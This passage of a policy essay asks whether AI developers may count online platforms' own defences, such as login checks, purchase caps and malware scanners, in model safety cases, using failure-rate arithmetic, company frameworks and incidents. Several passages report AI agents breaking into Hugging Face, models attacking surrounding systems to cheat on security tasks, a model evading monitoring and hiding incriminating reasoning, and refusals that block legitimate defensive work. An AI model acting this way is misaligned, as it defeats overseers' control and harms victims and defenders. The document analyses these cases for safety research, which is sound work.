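A developer using this formula could easily count the same defence twice. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI from past attacks and threat reports, and the victims of those attacks already had defences. A success rate taken from such incidents already reflects defences such as login checks, before the developer makes any deduction for them. The deduction makes more sense for a success rate measured on an undefended test network. Anterola and colleagues, for example, judge models' abilities partly by their results on The Last Ones, AISI's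 weakly defended range.

A defence that improves only one factor may also leave much of the added risk in place. In the nine scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor accounted for most of AI's effect. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative.

### How published templates treat outside defences

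*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer's main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The developer argues that the only serious risk comes from beginners misusing the assistant in one particular way, that its safeguards and procedures keep this risk below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A red team measures how long it takes to get round the safeguards. A statistical model then estimates how much harm the extra time prevents, since some would-be attackers give up.

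The example leaves society's defences out of scope, but explains how a developer could add them to the statistical model. These defences would lower either the harm from a successful attempt or the chance of success, both for people without AI and for people using the assistant with no safeguards. The example mentions hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as one such defence.

Because the model measures the risk that AI adds, such defences can raise the developer's figure for that risk as well as lower it. Suppose 2% of attempts at some fraud succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it, so AI adds four successes per hundred attempts. A platform defence that halves both rates reduces the addition to two. A defence that stops people but not agents might halve only the first rate, which would increase the addition to five even though attempts with AI would succeed as often as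 before.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place is also harder to support when a platform controls them. Part of the evidence for that claim is that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. But a shop's owner can remove its bot check at any time, and may want to if the check turns away customers' AI agents.

The example does allow for one outside service. The developer checks its users' identities, and could do so through login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. But the developer chooses that service, requires it for every account and has a red team try to get round it. So a safety case can include a protection that somebody else runs, at least when the developer has this much control over it.

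Timing is another difficulty. The imaginary developer gives itself a month to correct a problem. In a simulation with example values, a month was fast enough because risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards collapsed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works poorly for harm that is quick or needs few requests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator access within hours. Only the platform's own detection could help in time against agents that fast.

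*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer argues that the model lacks dangerous skills "even absent any safeguards", so the argument doesn't depend on the developer's own safeguards. But the developer still has to make assumptions about targets. Each attack scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target, and the target may be anything from hardened national infrastructure to a poorly protected system. The developer tests at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

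This argument therefore fails if the model can break into a badly secured shop, however strong the defences are at other platforms, such as banks. The developer could make a narrower claim, such as that the model cannot break into systems defended as well as a particular bank's. The developer would then need a test network with the same defences as the bank, and a separate argument for all the other targets.

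The narrower claim may also become harder to support. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and they cite the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign of this.

In their main experiment, which concerned a different gap between organisations, the team played the staff of an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the same model, concluding that scheming (an AI secretly working against its overseers) could not cause severe harm within Google. The team tried to build on that safety case.

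The published case was of little use to the robot maker. It assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The team also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker could accept losses of at most $10 million. Several objections to the original argument were also unresolved.

Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, which customers can build on. It would state the conditions under which the model is safe to use, describe how the model can fail, and give test results for a specific version. Suppliers of parts for cars and railways already provide documents of this kind. A developer that relies on a platform's defence is in the customer's position, and would need a similar document from the platform.

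### Multiplying two failure rates

The chance that harm gets past both a developer safeguard and a platform defence is

P(developer safeguard fails) × P(platform defence fails, given that the safeguard failed).

This rule holds whether or not the two failures are related. A developer who uses the platform's failure rate on ordinary attempts as the second factor is assuming that the failures are independent.

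Suppose, again with invented rates, that the developer's safeguards miss 2% of 10,000 harmful attempts, so 200 reach the platform. The platform stops 90% of ordinary attempts. If it does equally well against these 200, 20 get through, or 0.2% of the original 10,000. But if it stops only 30% of them, 140 get through, or 1.4%. The platform still helps in the second case, but a developer who assumed the 90% rate would have underestimated how many attempts get through by a factor of seven.

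The platform's overall success rate cannot show which case applies. A platform that stopped 90% of the 10,000 attempts would miss 1,000. Those 1,000 could include 20, 140 or all 200 of the attempts that the developer missed.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much this matters for checks on an AI agent's actions, in a test that included 560 actions the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The figures below count an action as caught if a check referred it to a human.

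| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges tended to miss the same actions, while the rules and the judge failed almost independently. Improving one check also did not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

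By analogy, a developer that monitors its agent with a language model might gain more from a shop's fixed spending cap than from a shop's AI fraud detector. The analogy is loose because all of Yang's checks read the same text, and nobody adapted attacks to get past them. Fixed rules can also be weak on their own. They missed 52.9% of a set of actions they had not been designed for.

Some attempts may defeat every layer for the same reason. For example, an agent that opens extra accounts to get its user the lowest price may pass both the developer's filter and the shop's checks, because neither the request nor any single account looks suspicious. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, includes a proof that adding layers cannot push the guaranteed failure rate below the share of such common failures. It lists shared training data and infrastructure as typical causes. If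 one attempt in 200 defeats all the layers for a shared reason, at least 0.5% of attempts will get through, however many layers there are.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten protections will fail together once in ten billion times. In the extreme case where the failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing.

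### Many targets

If an agent tries *n* targets, each with the same probability *p* of a break-in, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attacks 9,000 targets, about as many as the research model scanned in one of Anthropic's incidents, and has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking into each. Each target looks very safe, but the chance of at least one break-in is about 59%. To keep that chance below 1%, the chance per target would have to be less than about one in 900,000.

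A few weak sites can add more risk than thousands of strong ones. If 8,990 targets each have a one-in-a-million chance of a break-in and the other ten each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one break-in is about 65%, almost all of it from the ten weak sites.

Many real targets run the same software, so they are not independent. Suppose all 9,000 sites shared one program, and the agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a flaw in it. The chance of any break-in would be 0.01%, but an agent that found the flaw could enter all 9,000 sites. The expected number of break-ins is 0.9 whether the sites are independent or share the program. A developer that looked only at the chance of at least one break-in would think the shared-program case far safer.

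The formula also assumes that nobody reacts to failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues, in the 2024 framework, call it naive for this reason, because a developer that notices a failed attempt may shut its systems down. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds first is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding and a one-in-1,000 chance of leading somebody to stop the agent everywhere. The agent then succeeds before anyone stops it about 9% of the time, compared with 59% if it tries 9,000 targets and nobody reacts. An agent may also learn from attempts that nobody catches, which would raise its chances.

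A platform that notices and reports an attack can protect thousands of others, but only if the report reaches someone who can stop the agent. If a private individual runs the agent on a downloaded model, the model's developer cannot stop it even after receiving a report.

### The evidence a case would need

To count a platform's defence in a safety case, the developer would have to name the defence, test it against the new model, show how widely it applies and arrange to be told when it changes.

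| Evidence | Example that would support a claim | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A named defence | "These 50 shops hold any payment over $200 until the customer confirms it" | "Online shops have fraud checks" |
| Tests against the model to be released | The share of the new agent's attempts that the shops stop, among those that got past the developer's safeguards | The share of last year's bots that the shops stopped |
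| Coverage | The share of harmful attempts that would meet the defence | The share of popular sites that block some bots |
| Notice of changes | The shops agree to warn the developer before they relax the defence | The developer checks the shops once, on the release date |

Naming the defence also shows which routes it leaves open. Suppose an attacker can get into a company either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, each with a 10% chance of success. If the two are independent, the attacker's overall chance is 19%, and a defence that completely closes one route lowers it only to 10%.

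To measure the second factor in the calculation, the developer has to test the shop with attempts that its own safeguards have missed. If it switches off the safeguards and sends the shop 200 attempts, it learns how the shop handles ordinary attempts instead. If the safeguards miss 2% of attempts, the developer would have to make about 10,000 to get 200 that they miss. Even if the shop stopped 180 of those 200, the true share it stops could still plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%.

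The 2025 example case adds two conditions that would also apply here. The protections in the test should be no stronger than those in real use, so a test copy of the shop must not have stricter settings than the live site. The red team should also be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers the developer expects.

Coverage can matter more than the quality of the defence. If half of all harmful attempts go to shops with a defence that misses 10%, and half to shops without it, 55% get through overall. Combined with the developer's 2% miss rate, that lets 1.1% of attempts past both defences, compared with 0.2% if every shop had the defence. Surveys of homepages have shown that protection varies greatly between sites. Attackers can also choose where to go, and if they all choose undefended shops, the defence contributes nothing.

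Notice of changes matters because both the model and the platform keep changing. In the robot maker's case, any update to the AI model requires a new validation before the coding agent may merge code again. An update to a shop's login check could also invalidate a developer's test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on release, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case until the system goes out of service.

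The developer also needs a way to act on the notice. Goemans and colleagues include a procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. They also list objections to their plan, including that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If a shop warned that it was about to drop its login check, a developer that had published its model's weights could correct its safety case but could not take back the copies already in use.

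## What developers and regulators have counted so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding whether a strong model is safe to release. None of these frameworks lists platforms' defences among the protections that make a release acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do consider society's defences earlier, when they decide which dangers to track and how securely to store a model.

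The frameworks deal with much larger harms than discount fraud. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face would have fallen far below that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly concerns severe harm, though its latest version adds some lesser risks.

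| Framework | Protections counted when judging a release | Role of outside defences |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic's own | None named, though a general entry for other factors leaves room for them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's own, in all its examples | Background to the choice of risks and thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Google's own | A reason not to demand tighter security for some models |

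### Whose safeguards reduce the risk

Before a release, each company judges how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic defines this remaining risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Its regular risk reports must describe those mitigations and how well they work. They must also cover any other considerations that matter to the analysis, so Anthropic could discuss platforms' defences there.

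Anthropic has little reason to count online platforms' defences. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The most relevant threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and Anthropic expects it to apply mostly inside AI companies at first. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends protections that the organisation using the AI would run itself, including code review, monitoring and restricted access.

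OpenAI's staff must list the plausible routes to severe harm and, for each one, the safeguards that "either exist or should be implemented". They must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. That wording does not exclude a bank's login check, but OpenAI's sample arguments are all about the model, OpenAI's oversight of it, or the people who get access. The closest to a platform defence is the argument that a model cannot do harm because the system around it restricts its permissions. OpenAI can make that argument about a product it designs, but it does not control what an online shop lets a customer's account do.

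In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise this framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate. Those environments could include other people's websites, but the three safeguards OpenAI intends to build on are its own monitoring, alignment work and security.

Google DeepMind lists factors its staff could consider, including how well the company's mitigations work, how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, how widely the company will release the model, and how often similar misuse has happened before. Outside defences are not on the list, but they can affect the result. Google DeepMind accepts weaker mitigations if past misuse was rare or mild, and banks and shops may have helped keep it mild by stopping most of it. The company would then be relying on those defences without naming them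 or testing them against the new model.

All three companies allow one outside fact to count in favour of a release, which is what other AI developers have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that situation, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and finds that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve a decision that depends heavily on such a comparison. No framework gives a similar rule for counting a platform's strong safeguards in favour of a release.

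### Where society's defences make a difference

The clearest example of relying on outside defences involves stolen models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safety training. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to recommend how well the weights of each kind of dangerous model should be protected.

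For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It accepts that powerful states might want to steal such a model, but argues that a higher level is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society could respond to a theft with "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". It makes a similar argument about models that could manipulate people on a large scale, where it considers "social defenses" viable.

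Google DeepMind uses third-party defences here to justify a weaker developer safeguard, in a situation where most of the developer's other safeguards would be gone. It refers only to the potential of these defences, without naming them or saying how quickly they would have to work. A small shop that installs patches late might not benefit from them.

The argument also affects the recommended level less than it may seem. Google DeepMind recommends the same level for models that could help with chemical or biological attacks, even though it considers defences against some of those attacks hard to build. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, partly because there might be no effective defence against what a thief could build with it.

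In 2025 Google DeepMind also proposed using AI to prepare society for dangerous capabilities, for example by finding and patching flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. It called such measures "societal readiness mitigations". The developer would help to create these defences instead of relying on those platforms already have, and could in principle measure what had changed. The April 2026 framework does not list these mitigations among the factors for judging a release.

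OpenAI considers society's ability to cope when deciding which dangers its framework covers. It tracks a risk most closely only if the harm would be immediate or nobody could feasibly remedy it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way in 2025, saying that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The second reason identifies who should act, but it is not evidence that they have acted or that their defences work.

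OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on outside defences too. One way for a model to reach the "High" level is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. If those targets became much harder to attack, a model that counts as Critical today might no longer qualify. OpenAI would then require fewer safeguards for it, even though OpenAI never counted the better defences as a safeguard.

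### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied these thresholds to its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the coming model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later.

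Part of the evidence came from a test of other organisations' defences. Astra broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Here OpenAI did test named defences against the model it was about to release, as a safety case would require, but the defences failed, which increased the risk OpenAI had to address.

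In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI justifies releasing the model anyway by pointing to its own safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added software that reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised.

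The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen these protections. It did not make the release conditional on browser makers, banks or websites strengthening theirs.

For an agent that uses the web, the most relevant document is the launch summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It reports that in realistic browsing tests, Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. These results describe how the model behaves when it meets a control, and the summary does not claim that a site's login, rate limit or bot detection would stop the model if it misbehaved. This was one launch, and developers of other agents may have treated websites' checks differently.

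OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These findings might have given OpenAI a reason to consider platforms' defences, which do not depend on reading a model's reasoning and so might catch some of what the monitor misses. OpenAI instead pointed to the need for better ways of checking a model's alignment.

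Outside defences have come up more informally in the press. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI's models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks possible, where the attacker tries a great many possibilities. The best score of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% within three months. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes a reassurance from the same story: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

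That was a comment to the press rather than part of a release decision, and a later incident counts against it. Hugging Face was a defended environment, yet OpenAI's agents kept their access there for most of a weekend.

### Giving defenders the stronger model first

Developers can also try to improve outside defences by giving defenders early access to a model or its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme for security work and calls helping defenders "a central pillar" of its approach to safety.

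OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses much advanced security work and gave a small group of testers full access. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which platforms have had the chance to look for their own flaws.

OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it is confident that the model can help defenders while limiting misuse. This condition concerns the model's safeguards, and OpenAI has not tied wider access to a specific number of repaired flaws or share of important systems patched.

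*Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement from before Astra, reports that Codex Security, which scans code and proposes fixes, helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws. These repairs are useful, but a safety case would also need a count of the similar flaws that remain, because an attacker may need only one. If a model could find 10,000 flaws in the software that platforms use, repairing 3,000 would leave 7,000.

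The timing at Astra's launch was also tight. During testing, the model had found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On 1 September OpenAI was still reporting them to V8's maintainers. Neither that day's announcement nor the launch summary two days later reports a fix. Astra's public safeguards were meant to stop users from exploiting flaws like these in the meantime.

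Restricting a model puts defenders without access at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also prevent some legitimate work on closing security gaps. A company outside the programme could face the same problem as Hugging Face in July, when hosted models would not analyse the attack on its systems. Small platforms would probably be hurt most, since they have few security staff and are unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

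### What the rules require

Company frameworks came before the law and helped shape it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. As might be expected, the rules also leave the status of third-party defences largely open.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to addressing whether to count platforms' defences. It lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of risk that developers should consider, which gives them a reason to ask how well potential victims can protect themselves. But the Code gives no method for subtracting a platform's success rate from the estimated risk. The balance can also count against a release if a new model helps attackers more than defenders.

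SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they reduce catastrophic risks and how they review, before deployment, whether their measures are adequate. It does not specify whether those measures can include ones run by others. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see which protections a developer relies on, but it does not settle which ones the developer may count.

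In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It covers cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, among other risks, and includes procedures for reporting serious incidents to outsiders. The Preparedness Framework, whose examples all come from OpenAI's own safeguards, is still the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks.

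Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could do this in the short term under voluntary arrangements. Such a body could require a developer that relies on a platform's defence to show test results and the platform's agreement, but Anthropic does not discuss that case in its recommendations.

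## Whether third-party defences should count

Current frameworks and laws have no rule on whether a developer may count platforms' defences in its safety case. The arguments for counting them draw heavily on research into how society adapts to new technology.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what models can do or who gets to use them, for example by training a model to refuse some requests. Society can also adapt, which means reducing the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Speed limits are an older example of adaptation. They helped reduce pedestrian deaths without taking cars off the road. A ticket seller's purchase cap and a malware scanner at a package registry such as PyPI are also adaptations.

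### The case for counting them

AI agents can cause many harms only by using somebody's platform. An agent that resells concert tickets, for example, first has to buy them from the ticket seller. Bernardi and colleagues describe three stages at which society can intervene, by making a harmful use harder to attempt, making the attempt less likely to succeed, or reducing the damage afterwards. A ticket seller can do all three by requiring an account, capping purchases and cancelling tickets that turn up at a reseller.

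Platforms also have information that developers lack. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a scam email that asks someone to open a link. The email itself may be harmless, and the model that writes it has no access to the malicious page behind the link. To prevent such scams, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. Some accidents, such as an agent deleting its own user's files, involve no platform.

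A second premise is that risk depends on the setting in which a model is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while research on the most advanced AI mostly isn't tied to a specific use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that risks come partly from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies. To help measure such settings, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI risks and how well it can cope and adapt.

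Under this premise, the analysis covers weak defences as well as strong ones. The premise is also compatible with safeguards in the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Ignoring real defences also overstates the risk. In the earlier example of theft from customers' accounts, the expected loss was $100,000 a year with no defences and $4,000 with three. A regulator who saw only the higher figure might block a useful agent or demand safeguards that get in the way of honest users. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a filter on virology questions, which might hinder students and scientists as well as a bioterrorist.

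However, engineers often deliberately assume the worst when a mistake would have serious consequences. The $100,000 figure is wrong as a forecast, but it may be a sensible basis for deciding how good the developer's own safeguards must be.

The last premise concerns incentives. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little in it. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund has $2 million, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. If a developer's safety case could deduct the harm that a registry's new malware scanner prevents, the developer would have a reason to help pay for the scanner.

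That incentive exists only if the developer has to help pay for the scanner before counting it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) suggests a better basis for credit. It assesses what a company adds to society's resilience, such as tools that help customers notice when an agent fails, instead of treating that resilience as context for the company's decisions. Even if credit depended on such contributions, rival developers would benefit from the same scanner without paying, which would weaken the incentive.

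All four premises have some force, but they support preparing for AI more clearly than they support releasing it. Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of a model as given and ask how society can limit the harm. They have good reasons, since some developers release models without safeguards, users can cheaply remove safeguards from models they download, and thieves may steal others. But a developer's release decision helps determine how far a model spreads, and the researchers themselves advise developers to release models in stages so that society has time to adapt.

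Evidence on how well society has adapted is also limited. Bengio and colleagues call resilience a further layer of defence in depth, but describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". For example, plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI risks.

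### Objections that better evidence could answer

One objection is that the developer does not control third-party defences. Barrett and colleagues argue that Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming was really a claim about control, because it depended on Google's oversight. Similarly, a developer that relies on a shop's login check is partly claiming that the shop is careful.

Engineers rely on many things they do not control. A car maker cannot control the weather, but it can make a self-driving mode available only on dry roads. Similarly, a developer that hosts its own shopping agent can let the agent pay only at shops that hold large payments until the customer confirms them. The developer then needs evidence of which shops do this. A developer cannot set such a limit for a model that people download and run themselves.

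A platform can also change its defences without notice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a developer state which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate the safety case. A developer that relies on a shop's defences could include changes to those defences, require the shop to report them, and repeat its tests regularly in case the shop doesn't. If the shop dropped a bot check, the developer could stop its hosted agent from buying there. A warning that arrived the next day would be too late to prevent harm that takes only hours.

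Third, the platform may have tested its defence against weaker agents. Such tests can go out of date quickly, as the results from AISI's Zero Energy range show. A developer that had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there would have been wrong about that model's successor.

The obvious remedy is to test the new model before its release, under conditions that resemble the real defence. Because Zero Energy had no security team, among other limitations, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that users of the public version could break into a real company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders. Some defences also stay effective longer than others as agents improve. A more capable agent may find a new way into a network, but it cannot raise a correctly enforced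 limit of four tickets per card.

The objection that harmful agents choose the least defended target is harder to answer. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An incomplete clean-up after a break-in can make a target weaker still. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a break-in that another model had begun.

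How much this matters depends on whether another target would serve the attacker equally well. A reseller who wants tickets for one concert has to deal with whoever sells them, however strict that seller is. An attacker who wants to infect Python programmers has few alternatives to PyPI. But a criminal who wants to extort money from any small firm can try thousands and attack the weakest, so a strong defence at one firm mostly protects that firm. Researchers could test this by recording where agents go after a site turns them away.

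### Objections about who is responsible

One objection to counting third-party defences is that platforms never agreed to carry the risk. If a developer counts a package registry's malware scanner in its safety case and releases a model that uploads more malware, the registry has to examine more packages. If the scanner fails, the registry and its users suffer the loss. Better tests would not answer this objection, because even proof that the scanner catches 99% of malware would not show that the registry owes the developer this service.

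A developer could reply that any platform on the open internet has to expect harmful visitors, including agents built on other companies' models. Some platforms are also best placed to prevent the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. This supports expecting a ticket seller to count the tickets bought with one card, since it can do so easily. The principle gives much less support for expecting a firm of five people to withstand an agent that can find unknown flaws.

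Even where a platform is the cheapest place to stop a harm, someone else can pay for the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They argue that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones, but that the law has no tool to enforce this. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they favour resilience partly because it does not impose costs on AI companies. A registry that has to pay for more scanning might object for the same reason.

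Simons and colleagues report that technology companies have used the language of resilience to argue against regulation. They also warn that this language can pass responsibility to people who must then adjust to decisions they did not make. Safety cases, by contrast, are supposed to put the burden of proof on the developer, according to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A developer can count a platform's defence and still carry that burden if it gets the platform's consent, pays for the extra work and remains answerable for the whole argument if that defence fails.

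The remaining objection is that developers may weaken their own safeguards because they expect platforms to catch what gets through. Suppose a regulator allows at most 2% of 10,000 harmful attempts to succeed, and platforms stop 90% of those that reach them.

| | Developer may not count platforms | Developer may count platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Share the developer must stop | 98% | 80% |
| Attempts that reach platforms | 200 | 2,000 |
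| Attempts that succeed | 20 | 200 |
| Attempts that succeed if the platforms' defences fail | 200 | 2,000 |

The developer meets the limit on paper in both columns. But if it uses all the credit it gets for the platforms' defences, ten times as many attempts succeed, and the platforms face ten times as many attacks.

There is little evidence so far on whether developers would do this. Google DeepMind has cited society's potential defences as a reason not to demand tighter security for some models, though this had a limited effect on the level it recommends. A regulator could reduce the danger by setting a minimum for the developer's own safeguards. If they had to stop at least 95% of attempts before any outside defence counted, at most 500 attempts would reach the platforms and at most 50 would succeed. Evidence can help set that minimum, but someone still has to judge how much a developer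 may rely on others' defences.

### Four possible rules

The strictest rule would bar developers from counting third-party defences in a safety case. This rule is simple and hard to abuse, and developers would not have to predict what thousands of platforms will do. But it would treat a model as equally dangerous whether or not the platforms it visits are well defended, and it would give developers no reason to improve those defences.

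A regulator could instead treat the defences as an unquantified safety margin. The developer would have to meet the limit with its own safeguards, but could mention platforms' defences as a reason to think the real risk is lower. This suits a field in which most measures are untested, but it gives developers little reason to strengthen platforms' defences, since better ones would not change the result. Reviewers would also have to make sure the margin did not gradually become an excuse for weak safeguards.

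Under a third rule, the developer could count a defence against a named harm if the platform had agreed, the developer had tested the defence against the new model, and both kept monitoring it. This would address most of the objections about evidence, and the agreement could settle who pays. But negotiating with platforms takes time, and a small developer may have trouble getting their attention. A platform that sells its own agent might also refuse to help a rival.

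Several developers could also count the same defence. If a registry's staff can examine 100 suspicious packages a day, ten developers might each show that the staff can handle 100 a day from their own model, but the staff could not handle all 1,000. The registry would therefore have to keep track of everything it had promised developers. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that releases of models that anyone can download can each add an acceptable risk but together add a substantial one.

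The most permissive rule would count the defences fully, as part of the setting. Arguments for resilience over restrictions on AI come closest to this view, although they concern government policy more than safety cases. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that a serious attempt to keep dangerous models from most people would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor add that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would achieve only a short delay. If attackers will soon have similar models, society's defences will have to cope with them whatever one developer decides.

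But a few months can matter to defenders who are still repairing their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want society to use that time to invest in resilience, and they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that lack adequate defences. A full account of the setting has to include these poorly defended systems too.

### Tickets, packages and a small firm

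The four rules lead to different results for different harms.

| Rule | Buying tickets in bulk | Malware in a package registry | Intrusion into a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never count | The developer has to limit purchases itself | The developer has to prevent uploads itself | The developer has to prevent intrusions itself |
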